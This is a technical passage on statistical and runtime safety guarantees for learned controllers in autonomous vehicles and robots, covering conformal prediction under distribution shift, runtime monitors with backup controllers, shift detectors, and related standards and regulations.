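The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent recordings of the same traffic meet this condition, but successive errors from one drive usually don't, because they resemble each other. A long recording of one pedestrian therefore can't replace recordings of many pedestrians.

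New traffic breaks the assumption that future prediction errors will resemble those used for calibration. Suppose developers choose the 0.8-metre radius because it covers 90 per cent of errors in a quiet town, then use the car in a city where people often step out between parked vehicles. If 30 per cent of the errors there exceed 0.8 metres, coverage falls to 70 per cent. The calculation does not reveal this drop because it uses only the town's errors. More recordings from the town would make the estimate of its radius more precise, but that radius would still be too small for the city.

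Updating the network causes a similar problem, because the recorded errors came from the old weights. Developers can run the updated predictor on the calibration trajectories and compute a new radius, if the update did not train on those trajectories. For a predictor that learns many times a second, they would have to repeat this constantly.

### Adjusting the region after every forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate in the rank formula with a number α(t) that changes after every forecast:

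α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the truth fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast α(t) adjusts. With a target α of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which enlarges the next region. A hit raises α(t) by 0.001, which shrinks the next region, so it takes nine hits to cancel one miss.

This keeps the average miss rate near the target however the traffic changes. After T steps, the difference between the two is at most

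(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(Tγ).

With γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, this bound equals 91/T. The miss rate is therefore within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, and within about 0.9 points after 10,000.

Most of that allowance covers miss rates below the target. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives separate limits for deviations above and below the target. With the same settings, the miss rate can exceed the target by at most 11/T, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

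The proof needs no assumption about traffic because α(t) can't fall far below zero. Once α(t) is negative, the region becomes infinite and contains every position, so the next forecast can't miss and α(t) rises again. But an infinite region also leaves the planner with no permitted path, so the error bound can hold while the vehicle has no plan.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices with a coverage target of 90 per cent. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed calibration missed the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. They averaged coverage over about two years of trading. That may be enough for an investor, but it does not guarantee that a predicted region will contain a car's path during the few seconds when it passes a pedestrian.

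Suppose a planner makes two forecasts a second beside a crowd that is waiting to cross. Nobody moves for seven and a half minutes, so all 900 forecasts are right, α(t) rises from 0.1 to 1, and the region shrinks to almost nothing. Then the crowd starts to walk. In the worst case, every forecast misses for the next 56 seconds, 112 in all, because each miss lowers α(t) by only 0.009. The miss rate over the whole period is still 11 per cent, which is within the bound. The region would usually grow fast enough to end the misses sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Even a program that ignored the traffic could reach a long-run miss rate of 10 per cent by drawing an infinite region nine times out of ten and no region the tenth time.

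A larger γ shortens such clusters but makes the region unstable. With γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers α(t) from 0.1 to 0.01, and a second makes the region infinite. In one example, Dixit and colleagues ran nine values of γ from 0.0008 to 0.08 side by side and gave more weight to those that had worked best so far.

They also had to account for delay, because a planner that looks six steps ahead can't check its latest forecast until six steps later. It therefore adjusts the region using the forecast it made six steps ago. The long-run guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, they describe the region as a good measure of the error but prove nothing about its coverage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls the adaptive guarantee weaker, although it is available when the change in the data is large, sudden and unknown.

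### Allowing for a limited change

If developers can put an upper bound on how much the traffic will change, they can enlarge the radius in advance and keep a guarantee for each drive. One measure of change is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and the new traffic. If this distance is at most 5 per cent, an event with a probability of 95 per cent in the old traffic has a probability of at least 90 per cent in the new. With 99 recordings and a target of 90 per cent, developers would therefore use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

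If the distribution shift could be 10 per cent, no finite error radius would guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent, because the errors in that 10 per cent could be larger than any in the data. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) shows that the acceptable miss rate has to be greater than the assumed shift. This severely restricts a planner that splits a 5 per cent miss rate among 20 steps, since each step then tolerates a shift of less than 0.25 per cent.

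Hashemi and colleagues avoid the split by recording only the largest error on each trajectory, so one radius covers the whole trajectory. They first scale the errors so that the steps and quantities that are hardest to predict don't dominate the maximum. In unchanged traffic, 19 calibration trajectories are enough for 95 per cent coverage, while the union bound over 20 steps needs 399.

They use this to compute reachable sets for machines whose equations are unknown but which developers can simulate:

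1. Train a neural network to imitate the simulator.
2. Compute the network's reachable set with a verifier.
3. Measure the network's largest error on each of a separate set of simulated runs, and choose a radius that allows for the assumed difference between simulation and reality.
4. Enlarge the reachable set by that radius.

A real run then stays inside the enlarged set with the chosen probability. However, developers have to choose the allowance themselves, and the guarantee fails if the real difference is larger.

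A single error allowance for every kind of traffic would often make the regions around predicted trajectories too large to avoid. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reduce this allowance in *When Environments Shift* by using something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, to produce typical prediction errors for any given density. On the road, the vehicle measures the density, generates artificial errors for it, and uses them to calculate each region's radius.

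The artificial errors won't match the real ones exactly, so the method adds a margin. In the tests, this margin depends on r, a limit on how much any error would have to change to turn the artificial distribution into the real one. Ignoring the scaling, r = 0.1 metres increases a radius of 0.8 metres to 0.9 metres. Unlike a limit on total variation, this limit allows every error to grow slightly but none to grow a lot.

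Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r cannot be known without prior information. They estimate it from a few real trajectories, or calculate it from how well the diffusion model fits data it has not seen. For a traffic density with no data, they use data from the most similar densities. The guarantee therefore depends on new traffic resembling a mixture of known kinds.

They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two others. In ten environments, the other vehicles moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data and headed for goals increasingly far to the side. The observed quantity was the other vehicles' average sideways speed. They trained the diffusion model on data from five of these environments, and the other five were new to it. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

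When the vehicle followed its first plan without correction, an error radius calculated from the original traffic led to frequent safety violations, and one calculated from artificial errors without a margin led to some. With the margin, coverage reached the target in all ten environments and safety was nearly perfect. Replanning at every step let the vehicle correct its path, which prevented many collisions for the versions without a margin, even when their predicted regions did not contain the actual trajectory.

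Planning took 42 milliseconds per step on its own and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial errors. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation's time step was only 0.125 seconds. A vehicle might save time by generating new errors only when the traffic changes. The tests don't cover a series of changes during one drive or changes that the vehicle itself causes.

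In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a network helps to set the safe distance by estimating the safety margin during operation. Its estimates are imperfect, and the robot did not exactly meet its target of 99 per cent safety. Several parts of the method also rely on earlier data, so a distribution shift would weaken it further.

### When the vehicle changes the traffic

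A planner can cause a distribution shift by using its new radius. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's movements don't affect how pedestrians behave, which they consider roughly true of a cautious car. But people may be more likely to cross in front of a car that keeps its distance. The radius affects how the car drives and therefore how people behave, which in turn determines how large the radius needs to be.

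For example, suppose people swerve less when the car stays further away, so that when it keeps a radius of r metres, 90 per cent of the prediction errors are below 1.5 − 0.25r metres. Developers who collect data without any margin would calculate a radius of 1.5 metres. Once the car uses that radius, people swerve less, and 1.125 metres seems enough. When the car uses 1.125 metres, people swerve more again, and it needs about 1.22 metres. Further rounds settle at 1.2 metres, where the radius in use equals the radius needed.

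Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calibrate repeatedly in this way, and move only part of the way to the new radius in each round to avoid large swings. They prove that the process converges if

L_MPC × L_CP < 1.

L_MPC is the most that the traffic's behaviour can change per unit of change in the radius, and L_CP is the most that the calculated radius can change per unit of change in behaviour. In the example, their product is 0.25, so each full round removes three quarters of the remaining error. If their product were 1.2, the error could grow from round to round.

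The simulations involved two or three vehicles that had to reach their goals without colliding. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a calibrated region, and the acceptable miss rate was 15 per cent. In the three-vehicle test, all three did, and the acceptable miss rate was 10 per cent.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Collisions | Positions outside the region | Goal reached without collision |
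|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| 2 | once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | none | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | repeated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | repeated, with retraining | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The same calibration produced regions that were far too large with two vehicles and much too small with three. Some of the two-vehicle runs ended in deadlock, and with three vehicles 40.4 per cent of positions fell outside the regions. Developers therefore can't correct for this kind of shift by always adding or always removing a small margin.

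Repeated calibration brought the miss rate much closer to the target, and retraining the predictor in each round gave the highest success rates. The improvement of "up to 9.6%" in the paper's summary is a relative figure, for a rise from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent. With two vehicles, repeated calibration caused slightly more collisions than a single calibration but far fewer deadlocks.

The process may not converge in practice. With three vehicles and no retraining, the regions seemed to settle after four rounds but started changing again when Binny and Dixit continued. The guarantee also applies only after convergence. In the first round of the two-vehicle test, which used no margin, 42.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision, a rate acceptable only in simulation.

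Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. They start with a radius r that is large enough to be safe and record how people behave around the car. From these data they calculate q, the radius that would have been enough. Before the car changes its driving, they allow for the most that people could change theirs in response. If q is no greater than r, the next radius is

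(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Here κ is an upper bound on how much people's paths change per unit change in the radius. It is the product of two bounds, one on how much the car's commands change with the radius and one on how much people's paths change with the commands.

In the pedestrian example, if the car starts with 3 metres, 0.75 metres would be enough. If it then used 0.75 metres, people would swerve more, and it would need 1.31. With κ = 0.25, the formula instead gives 1.2 metres, which is exactly enough. The formula reaches this final value in one step because the people in this example react as strongly as κ allows.

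The formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank and settled. When they recalibrated in each round but left out the allowance for people's reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds before it recovered.

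In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius of the error bound shrank from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and about 1 metre after five, and coverage stayed above 90 per cent. None of the methods compared caused a collision, probably because the other quadcopters had also learned to avoid collisions. The radius converged even though the test used κ = 0.6, a value the proof does not cover.

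Each round's safety guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence, so over 20 rounds the union bound gives no assurance that all the guarantees hold. Developers could raise the confidence to 99.75 per cent per round, which gives 95 per cent over all 20. With 1,000 trajectories in each round, they would only need to use the 955th smallest error as the bound instead of the 939th.

A harder problem is that κ is useful only if people react gradually. A pedestrian at a kerb may cross if a car approaches at 29 kilometres per hour and wait if it approaches at 30. Two almost identical drives then lead to very different paths, and no useful value of κ covers the difference. The limit also tends to grow with the length of the forecast. If a small difference in someone's path can grow by 10 per cent at each step, it can be 117 times as large after 50 steps.

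*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes methods that guarantee coverage after each update from those that only converge to a stable state. Its method, too, uses bounds on how much an update can change the errors, and divides the calculation among several robots.

### Coverage for one driver or pedestrian

Even when traffic stays the same, a prediction region with 90 per cent coverage across a population can cover some people poorly. Suppose 80 per cent of pedestrians are predictable, and the region covers their trajectories 99 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent often change direction suddenly, and it covers theirs only 54 per cent of the time. Average coverage is 90 per cent, so the guarantee holds, but the region misses nearly half of the second group's trajectories.

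If the vehicle can recognise a group in advance, such as cyclists or children, developers can calibrate a separate radius for it. The counting argument then applies within the group. Each group needs its own data, so covering ten groups at 95 per cent over 20 steps would take at least 3,990 trajectories under the union bound. This doesn't work for groups the vehicle can't recognise in advance, such as people who are about to change their minds.

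Without further assumptions, no finite region can guarantee 90 per cent coverage for every kind of person, however small the groups are. If a group contains only people with exactly the same height, speed, route and intentions, the calibration data will probably include none of them, so the data can't rule out very large errors for that group.

A robot that works with the same person every day can set its error bound from that person's own sessions. If the sessions are exchangeable, the largest prediction error across nine earlier sessions gives a radius with 90 per cent coverage for the tenth. This coverage is an average over sets of ten sessions, and the guarantee fails if the person learns, tires or recovers from an injury in the meantime.

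The adaptive method doesn't require her sessions to be alike. Dixit and colleagues calibrate it on past errors from a single trajectory, so its long-run average miss rate can apply to one person. The wrist predictor makes about 20 forecasts a second, or 1,000 in 50 seconds. With a target miss rate of 10 per cent and γ = 0.01, at most 11.1 per cent of the one-step forecasts in that time can miss, even if the person's movements and the network's weights keep changing. The misses may still all occur during one sudden reach towards the robot.

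This guarantee gives almost no assurance for a pedestrian the vehicle has not observed before. If the vehicle starts with α(t) = 0.1 and observes her every 0.4 seconds, her position can fall outside the predicted region in all of the first 12 forecasts before the region becomes infinite. That takes 4.8 seconds, and she may already have crossed the road by then.

A bound for one particular pedestrian at one particular moment must come from physical limits rather than statistics. If she can't move faster than 3 metres per second, she will be within 3 metres of her current position after one second, whatever she intends and however unusual her behaviour. After three seconds the radius is 9 metres, which is wide enough to block most streets, and the bound still doesn't cover someone who runs faster than the assumed limit.

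## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Worst-case limits on how people can move are too wide for planning a whole route, but a runtime monitor can use them to check whether a car could still stop or swerve in time after its next command. The learned controller can choose any command, but the monitor lets it through only if it passes this check. Otherwise a backup controller takes over. Developers then have to prove the safety of the monitor and the backup, but not of the learned controller.

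Early versions of this method, known as shielding, calculate in advance every state from which the backup is safe. This calculation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and each obstacle's position adds more variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by checking only the state the robot is about to enter.

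### One decision

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 metres per second. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The van is 11.2 metres away, and the network commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

1. The monitor simulates this command for one step. The car moves 1 metre and reaches 10.2 metres per second.
2. From there, it simulates the backup controller, which brakes fully. The car needs another 10.4 metres to stop, 11.4 in total, so it would hit the van.
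3. The monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes now, which takes 10 metres.

If the network had commanded a constant speed, the car would have needed 11 metres in total, and the monitor would have let the command through. The monitor repeats the check at every step and returns control to the network as soon as a command passes, so an intervention can be very short.

The simulation's maximum length must be long enough for the backup to finish. This car takes just over two seconds to stop, so with a limit of 20 steps the monitor would reject the command even on an empty road. If the calculation does not finish in time, the monitor treats the command as unsafe and uses the backup.

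A car that starts in a state from which the backup can stop it safely always has a safe way to stop. The proof goes step by step. A command that passes the monitor's check takes the car to another such state, and if a command fails, the car follows a backup manoeuvre that the monitor has already checked.

This proof holds for any network, whatever its size and even if its weights change between commands, because the monitor checks each command the current weights produce. The weights don't have to stay in a certified region, as they do in SafeAdapt, and the robot doesn't have to repeat a proof about the network when they change. However, a badly adapted network may trigger the backup so often that the robot never finishes its task. Developers also have to change the monitor's definition of a safe state if a new user needs a lower force limit.

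### Legal movements and fail-safe trajectories

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

Pek and Althoff describe the method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Any planner, including a learned one, can propose the intended trajectory. The monitor computes everywhere that other road users could legally reach, allowing for measurement errors. It then finds the last moment at which the car could safely leave the intended trajectory, and plans a fail-safe trajectory from that point, by braking or swerving. The car may follow the intended trajectory only until that moment. If the monitor has not found a new fail-safe trajectory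 by then, the car follows the old one.

A fail-safe trajectory has to end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example at a sufficient distance behind another car. If the car ahead can brake at least as hard, this distance is

v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + vr,

where v and a are the controlled car's speed and braking rate, u and b are those of the car ahead, and r is the reaction time. The vehicle tests assumed braking rates of 4 and 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars drive at 50 kilometres per hour, the required distance is 9 metres.

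Assuming that other road users obey traffic rules shrinks the regions they are predicted to occupy. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) gives the example of a left turn recorded in Munich. For three seconds, the monitor could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car, because the controlled car could not clear the junction until a cyclist had passed. The fail-safe trajectory therefore stopped before the junction. The monitor approved the turn once the cyclist had passed. Its prediction allowed for one oncoming car going straight on or turning left, but excluded a right turn because that would have brought the car illegally close behind the controlled one.

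Pek tested the method on two other recorded situations, a lane change in dense traffic and pedestrians crossing illegally. Live tests among several other road users would have been too dangerous. Like other tests on recordings, these don't show how traffic would respond to the vehicle.

### Vehicle tests and a recorded commute

Pek and Althoff also ran 127 tests with a real BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users, and the BMW avoided a collision in every test. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the BMW weave from side to side. When the BMW accelerated towards a foam car, the monitor stopped it directly in front of the obstacle. In another test, a simulated car cut in about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

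To measure how often the monitor would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They then ran the monitor on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the intended trajectory. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) failed. They examined each failure by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

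| Cause of the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | no |
| Planning software found no solution | 14 | no |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

More than half of the failures were false alarms. The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so there was about one false alarm every 26 seconds, although they came in clusters. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent. At the average speed of the drives, this means braking at about 2 metres per second squared, which most passengers would feel, although Pek and Althoff suggest that they would not immediately notice it.

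TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* quotes Althoff as saying that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The recorded commute, however, suggests a small loss, at least until developers add the missing rules.

### What "not causing" an accident leaves out

A car can avoid causing an accident but still fail to prevent one. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex objected that a system based on how people actually behave might prevent collisions that this one would allow. He said it would be "cold comfort" to a victim's family that the autonomous car was not strictly to blame. For example, if a driver approaches a red light too fast to stop, a monitor that assumes the driver will obey the light may let the controlled car enter the junction when a careful human would wait.

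Pek and Althoff reply that their prediction adjusts when a particular road user breaks a rule. This helps only if the violation becomes visible early enough.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed physical limits. The vehicle tests assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, but joggers are often faster. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 5, the required distance in the earlier example rises from 9 to 16 metres.

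When the car brakes in its own lane, the monitor ignores the vehicles behind the car, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A false alarm could therefore lead to a rear-end collision for which the driver behind is legally responsible.

Newer systems use the same structure with other planners. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a large language model, and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel.

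### Detecting changed inputs

A shield reacts within a fraction of a second, but it doesn't detect slow changes such as a deteriorating camera. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a detector for these changes. After each episode, such as one docking manoeuvre, a small neural network receives one new image and one old image in random order and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time.

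The detector keeps a score that starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The detector raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. When both outcomes are equally likely, the expected score stays at 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. This limit applies to the whole period of use, not to each episode.

| Test | Runs | Average episodes until alarm | Errors |
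|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runway, day turns to evening | 100 | 14.45 | no misses |
| Simulated runway, camera knocked askew | 100 | 21.8 | no misses |
| Simulated runway, no change | 300 | – | 2 false alarms |
| Real robot, docking target deteriorates | 1 | 21 | none |

An earlier detector needed an average of 161 episodes to detect the change to evening and missed it in 34 of 100 runs. The real robot floated across a smooth table towards a docking target, steering by what its camera saw (visual servoing). The researchers covered a little more of the target after each episode. The alarm came at episode 21 and the robot failed at episode 30, which left nine episodes to intervene.

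The limit on false alarms assumes that episodes are exchangeable as long as nothing changes. There is no similar limit on misses, because a small enough change can't be distinguished from chance. The detector is also unsuitable for sudden dangers, since even 12 correct guesses in a row raise the score only to 95.

The detector reacts even more slowly after a long period without change, because equal numbers of correct and wrong guesses gradually reduce its score. After 100 normal episodes, it would typically take 44 correct guesses in a row to raise an alarm. The tests don't show this delay because the change was already present or began when monitoring started. Developers could reset the score regularly, but each reset would add another chance of a false alarm.

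### Predicting that a rule will be broken

Changed inputs may be harmless. Lee and Lin argue in *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that monitoring the safety rule itself is less conservative than reacting to every distribution shift. Their 2025 monitor uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction. They report that it raises timely alarms and catches a competitive share of violations, but they give no rates.

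Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. One rule for a simulated aircraft is

G[0,105] (h ≥ 60),

which means that the altitude h must be at least 60 feet at every step from 0 to 105. The monitor predicts the rest of the flight and calculates the smallest margin above 60 feet. It then subtracts a bound on the prediction error. If the lowest predicted altitude is 75 feet and the bound is 10, a margin of 5 feet remains. If the bound is 18, the monitor can't confirm that the flight will be safe, although the prediction itself obeys the rule.

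In the test, the monitor observed 100 steps and predicted the next five. Random variation in altitude had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in use. Zhao and colleagues wanted the error bound to hold in 80 per cent of flights. To allow for the small increase in variation, they had to use roughly the 94th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. The monitor reached its target with this allowance, but the same direct method missed it without the allowance.

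The 80 per cent target means that at most 20 per cent of all flights can pass the check and then break the rule. This is a weak guarantee when violations are rare, because if only 5 per cent of flights break the rule, a monitor that never raises an alarm also stays within the limit. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Zhao and colleagues measure how often the bound holds, which is not the same as a false-alarm or miss rate.

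As with other allowances for distribution shift, developers need an upper limit on the size of the shift. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift in their robot-arm test from 800 runs under the old conditions and 800 under the new ones, but a robot entering a new environment has no runs there yet.

### When the monitor relies on a bad sensor

Bastani's shield relies on accurate obstacle positions, and Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. But the monitor may use the same camera that has deteriorated. In the example with the van, if the camera measures a gap of 11.2 metres when the true gap is 9.2 metres, the monitor lets the car hold its speed for one more step before braking. The car then hits the van at about 4 metres per second.

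One remedy is to allow for measurement errors. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) replaces each measured state with a set of possible states, which also accounts for other drivers' decisions. If the set includes the true gap, the monitor brakes in time. The set depends on a bound on camera errors, and someone has to keep that bound valid as the camera ages, as with proofs that rely on such a bound. A wider bound makes the monitor intervene more often, and no bound helps if the camera misses a pedestrian.

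A second sensor of a different kind, such as radar alongside a camera, can detect obstacles that the first one misses. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases. But heavy spray can affect both sensors, so their failures may not be independent. If the radar fails in 1 per cent of the cases where the camera does, both miss the pedestrian once in 100,000 cases, which is ten times as often. A monitor that brakes for an obstacle reported by either sensor also brakes for false alarms from either one.

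An input-shift detector might pick up that someone has knocked the camera out of alignment. In Luo's test, detection took about 22 episodes, and until then a shield relying on that camera would have used wrong positions.

### Wrong models and sampled disturbances

The monitor's simulation also needs accurate physics. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, a monitor that still assumes 5 will brake too late.

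Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, add random disturbances to the simulation. The monitor simulates the network's command and the backup manoeuvre K times, each with different disturbances, and accepts the command only if every run is safe. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the probability of failure is at most ε, it needs

K = ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)),

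rounded up. With both values at 1 per cent, K is 459. In their experiments, the method was up to more than 100 times as fast as an earlier sampling method at the same confidence. They also state that it extends to learned controllers that change over time.

This guarantee applies to one decision. To cover unlimited time, the method lowers the allowed failure probability at every step. With ten commands a second and a total of 1 per cent for both ε and δ, each decision would need about a billion simulations after one minute. Bastani and colleagues therefore expect practical systems to keep this probability constant and accept a guarantee for each step rather than for unlimited time.

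The disturbances must also come from the assumed distribution. Random variation around a braking rate of 5 doesn't represent brakes that have permanently weakened to 4. The method can treat the braking rate as uncertain, but developers then have to specify in advance how likely each value is.

### Somewhere to stop, and the cost of stopping

A backup controller needs a safe state it can bring the system to. Bastani's examples are a walking robot standing upright and a quadcopter hovering in place. Stopping is not safe everywhere, so Pek's fail-safe trajectories stop before or after a junction but never inside it. A car in a long tunnel may have nowhere safe to stop within reach. Switching off an exoskeleton's motors may be safe while the wearer is sitting but dangerous when they are halfway down the stairs.

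Unnecessary stops are a problem even where stopping is safe. Kehler (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning*, notes that an overcautious robot in a professional kitchen may stall or block other people's work. Kehler's program simulates the robot's movement from many nearby positions to estimate where it would get stuck, then adjusts the planner so that the robot can still reach its goal. This made the planner more reliable in simulations of a ground robot and a robot arm on a mobile base.

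A more detailed model of traffic law would prevent many of the monitor's false alarms. Adding right-of-way rules alone would prevent 33 of the 54 in the recorded commute, but the car's safety would then also depend on other drivers giving way when they should.

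## Standards, software updates and recalls

In Europe, Japan and other places that apply United Nations vehicle regulations, an approval authority decides whether the proofs, tests and monitors for a car's learned controller are enough before the car goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which don't yet cover how well a car drives itself. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts mainly when a defect appears on the road. NHTSA aims to finalise competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

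Neither system normally requires a mathematical proof about a neural network. Developers list what could go wrong (a hazard analysis) and test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They present the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also describe how they will manage later changes. Assessors examine part of the evidence and audit the company's procedures.

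A proof can support one claim in a safety case. The five-second cruise control proof, for example, could support the claim that the network does not accelerate dangerously when the car ahead brakes gently. The developers would need separate evidence for the proof's assumptions about the radar, the brakes and the installed weights.

### Three safety standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against low sun. Developers define the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the vehicle is designed for) and look for conditions within it that could trigger dangerous behaviour. They test known hazardous situations and use long drives and varied simulations to find others. Some will remain undiscovered, so developers also set a limit on the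 remaining risk before release and keep looking for hazards while the vehicles are in use.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. Developers have to identify which properties of a dataset matter for safety, such as having enough pictures of children at dusk, and check that the data have them. They also have to keep test data separate from training data, monitor the network in use, and repeat the relevant checks when they retrain it.

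UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. For instance, developers must explain how the vehicle detects that it is leaving its operational design domain and what it does then. They also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. Suppose the safety case claims that a camera's position error exceeds its bound in fewer than one picture in a million. If the rate measured across the fleet is ten in a million, the claim is false, even if no car has crashed.

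Such monitoring can reveal when a sensor bound stops holding, which addresses a weakness in proofs that depend on that bound. But none of the three standards sets a crash rate or test mileage that every vehicle must meet. Developers propose most of the thresholds, so two vehicles that follow the same standard can differ greatly in safety.

### Rules for software that changes after approval

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. A manufacturer needs an audited process for managing updates, and the certificate for that process lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer records which vehicles are affected and works out whether the update could change any function that an authority has approved. If it could, the manufacturer has to return to the authority before installing the update.

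The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. This definition fits fleet-wide updates well, but a car that adjusts its model's weights to suit its driver receives no package, so it is unclear whether the regulation covers that kind of learning.

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to cars that steer and keep their distance by themselves on motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour, with a driver available to take over. It combines driving tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis, and relies on Regulation No. 156 for software updates. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for a much wider range of automated driving systems. The draft is based on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring once the systems are in use.

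The EU AI Act explicitly covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. An unplanned change that affects compliance normally requires a new assessment. If the company describes future changes as part of the first assessment, changes within that description don't require another one. This rule can apply to both a fleet-wide update and learning on one machine.

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars. Instead, the EU has to write corresponding requirements into its vehicle laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act covers AI safety components in machinery and medical devices. The requirements for those components were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

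The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots. It uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machine learning systems whose behaviour can develop. A robot with such a system must stay within its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how its behaviour is meant to evolve. Neither the robot nor its operator may change its settings or rules during learning if this could create a hazard. A new assessment can be required if a later software change that the manufacturer didn't plan adds a hazard or increases a risk.

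An independent body has to assess self-evolving systems that perform safety functions, which gives developers a reason to avoid using learning in those functions. For example, if a robot arm uses a learned planner but a conventional monitor stops the arm when it gets near people, the monitor performs the safety function.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. The plan describes the changes, the method for making and testing each one, and their benefits and risks. A company that follows the plan doesn't need new permission for each change. The FDA's guidance allows both changes made to every device and changes that differ from patient to patient.

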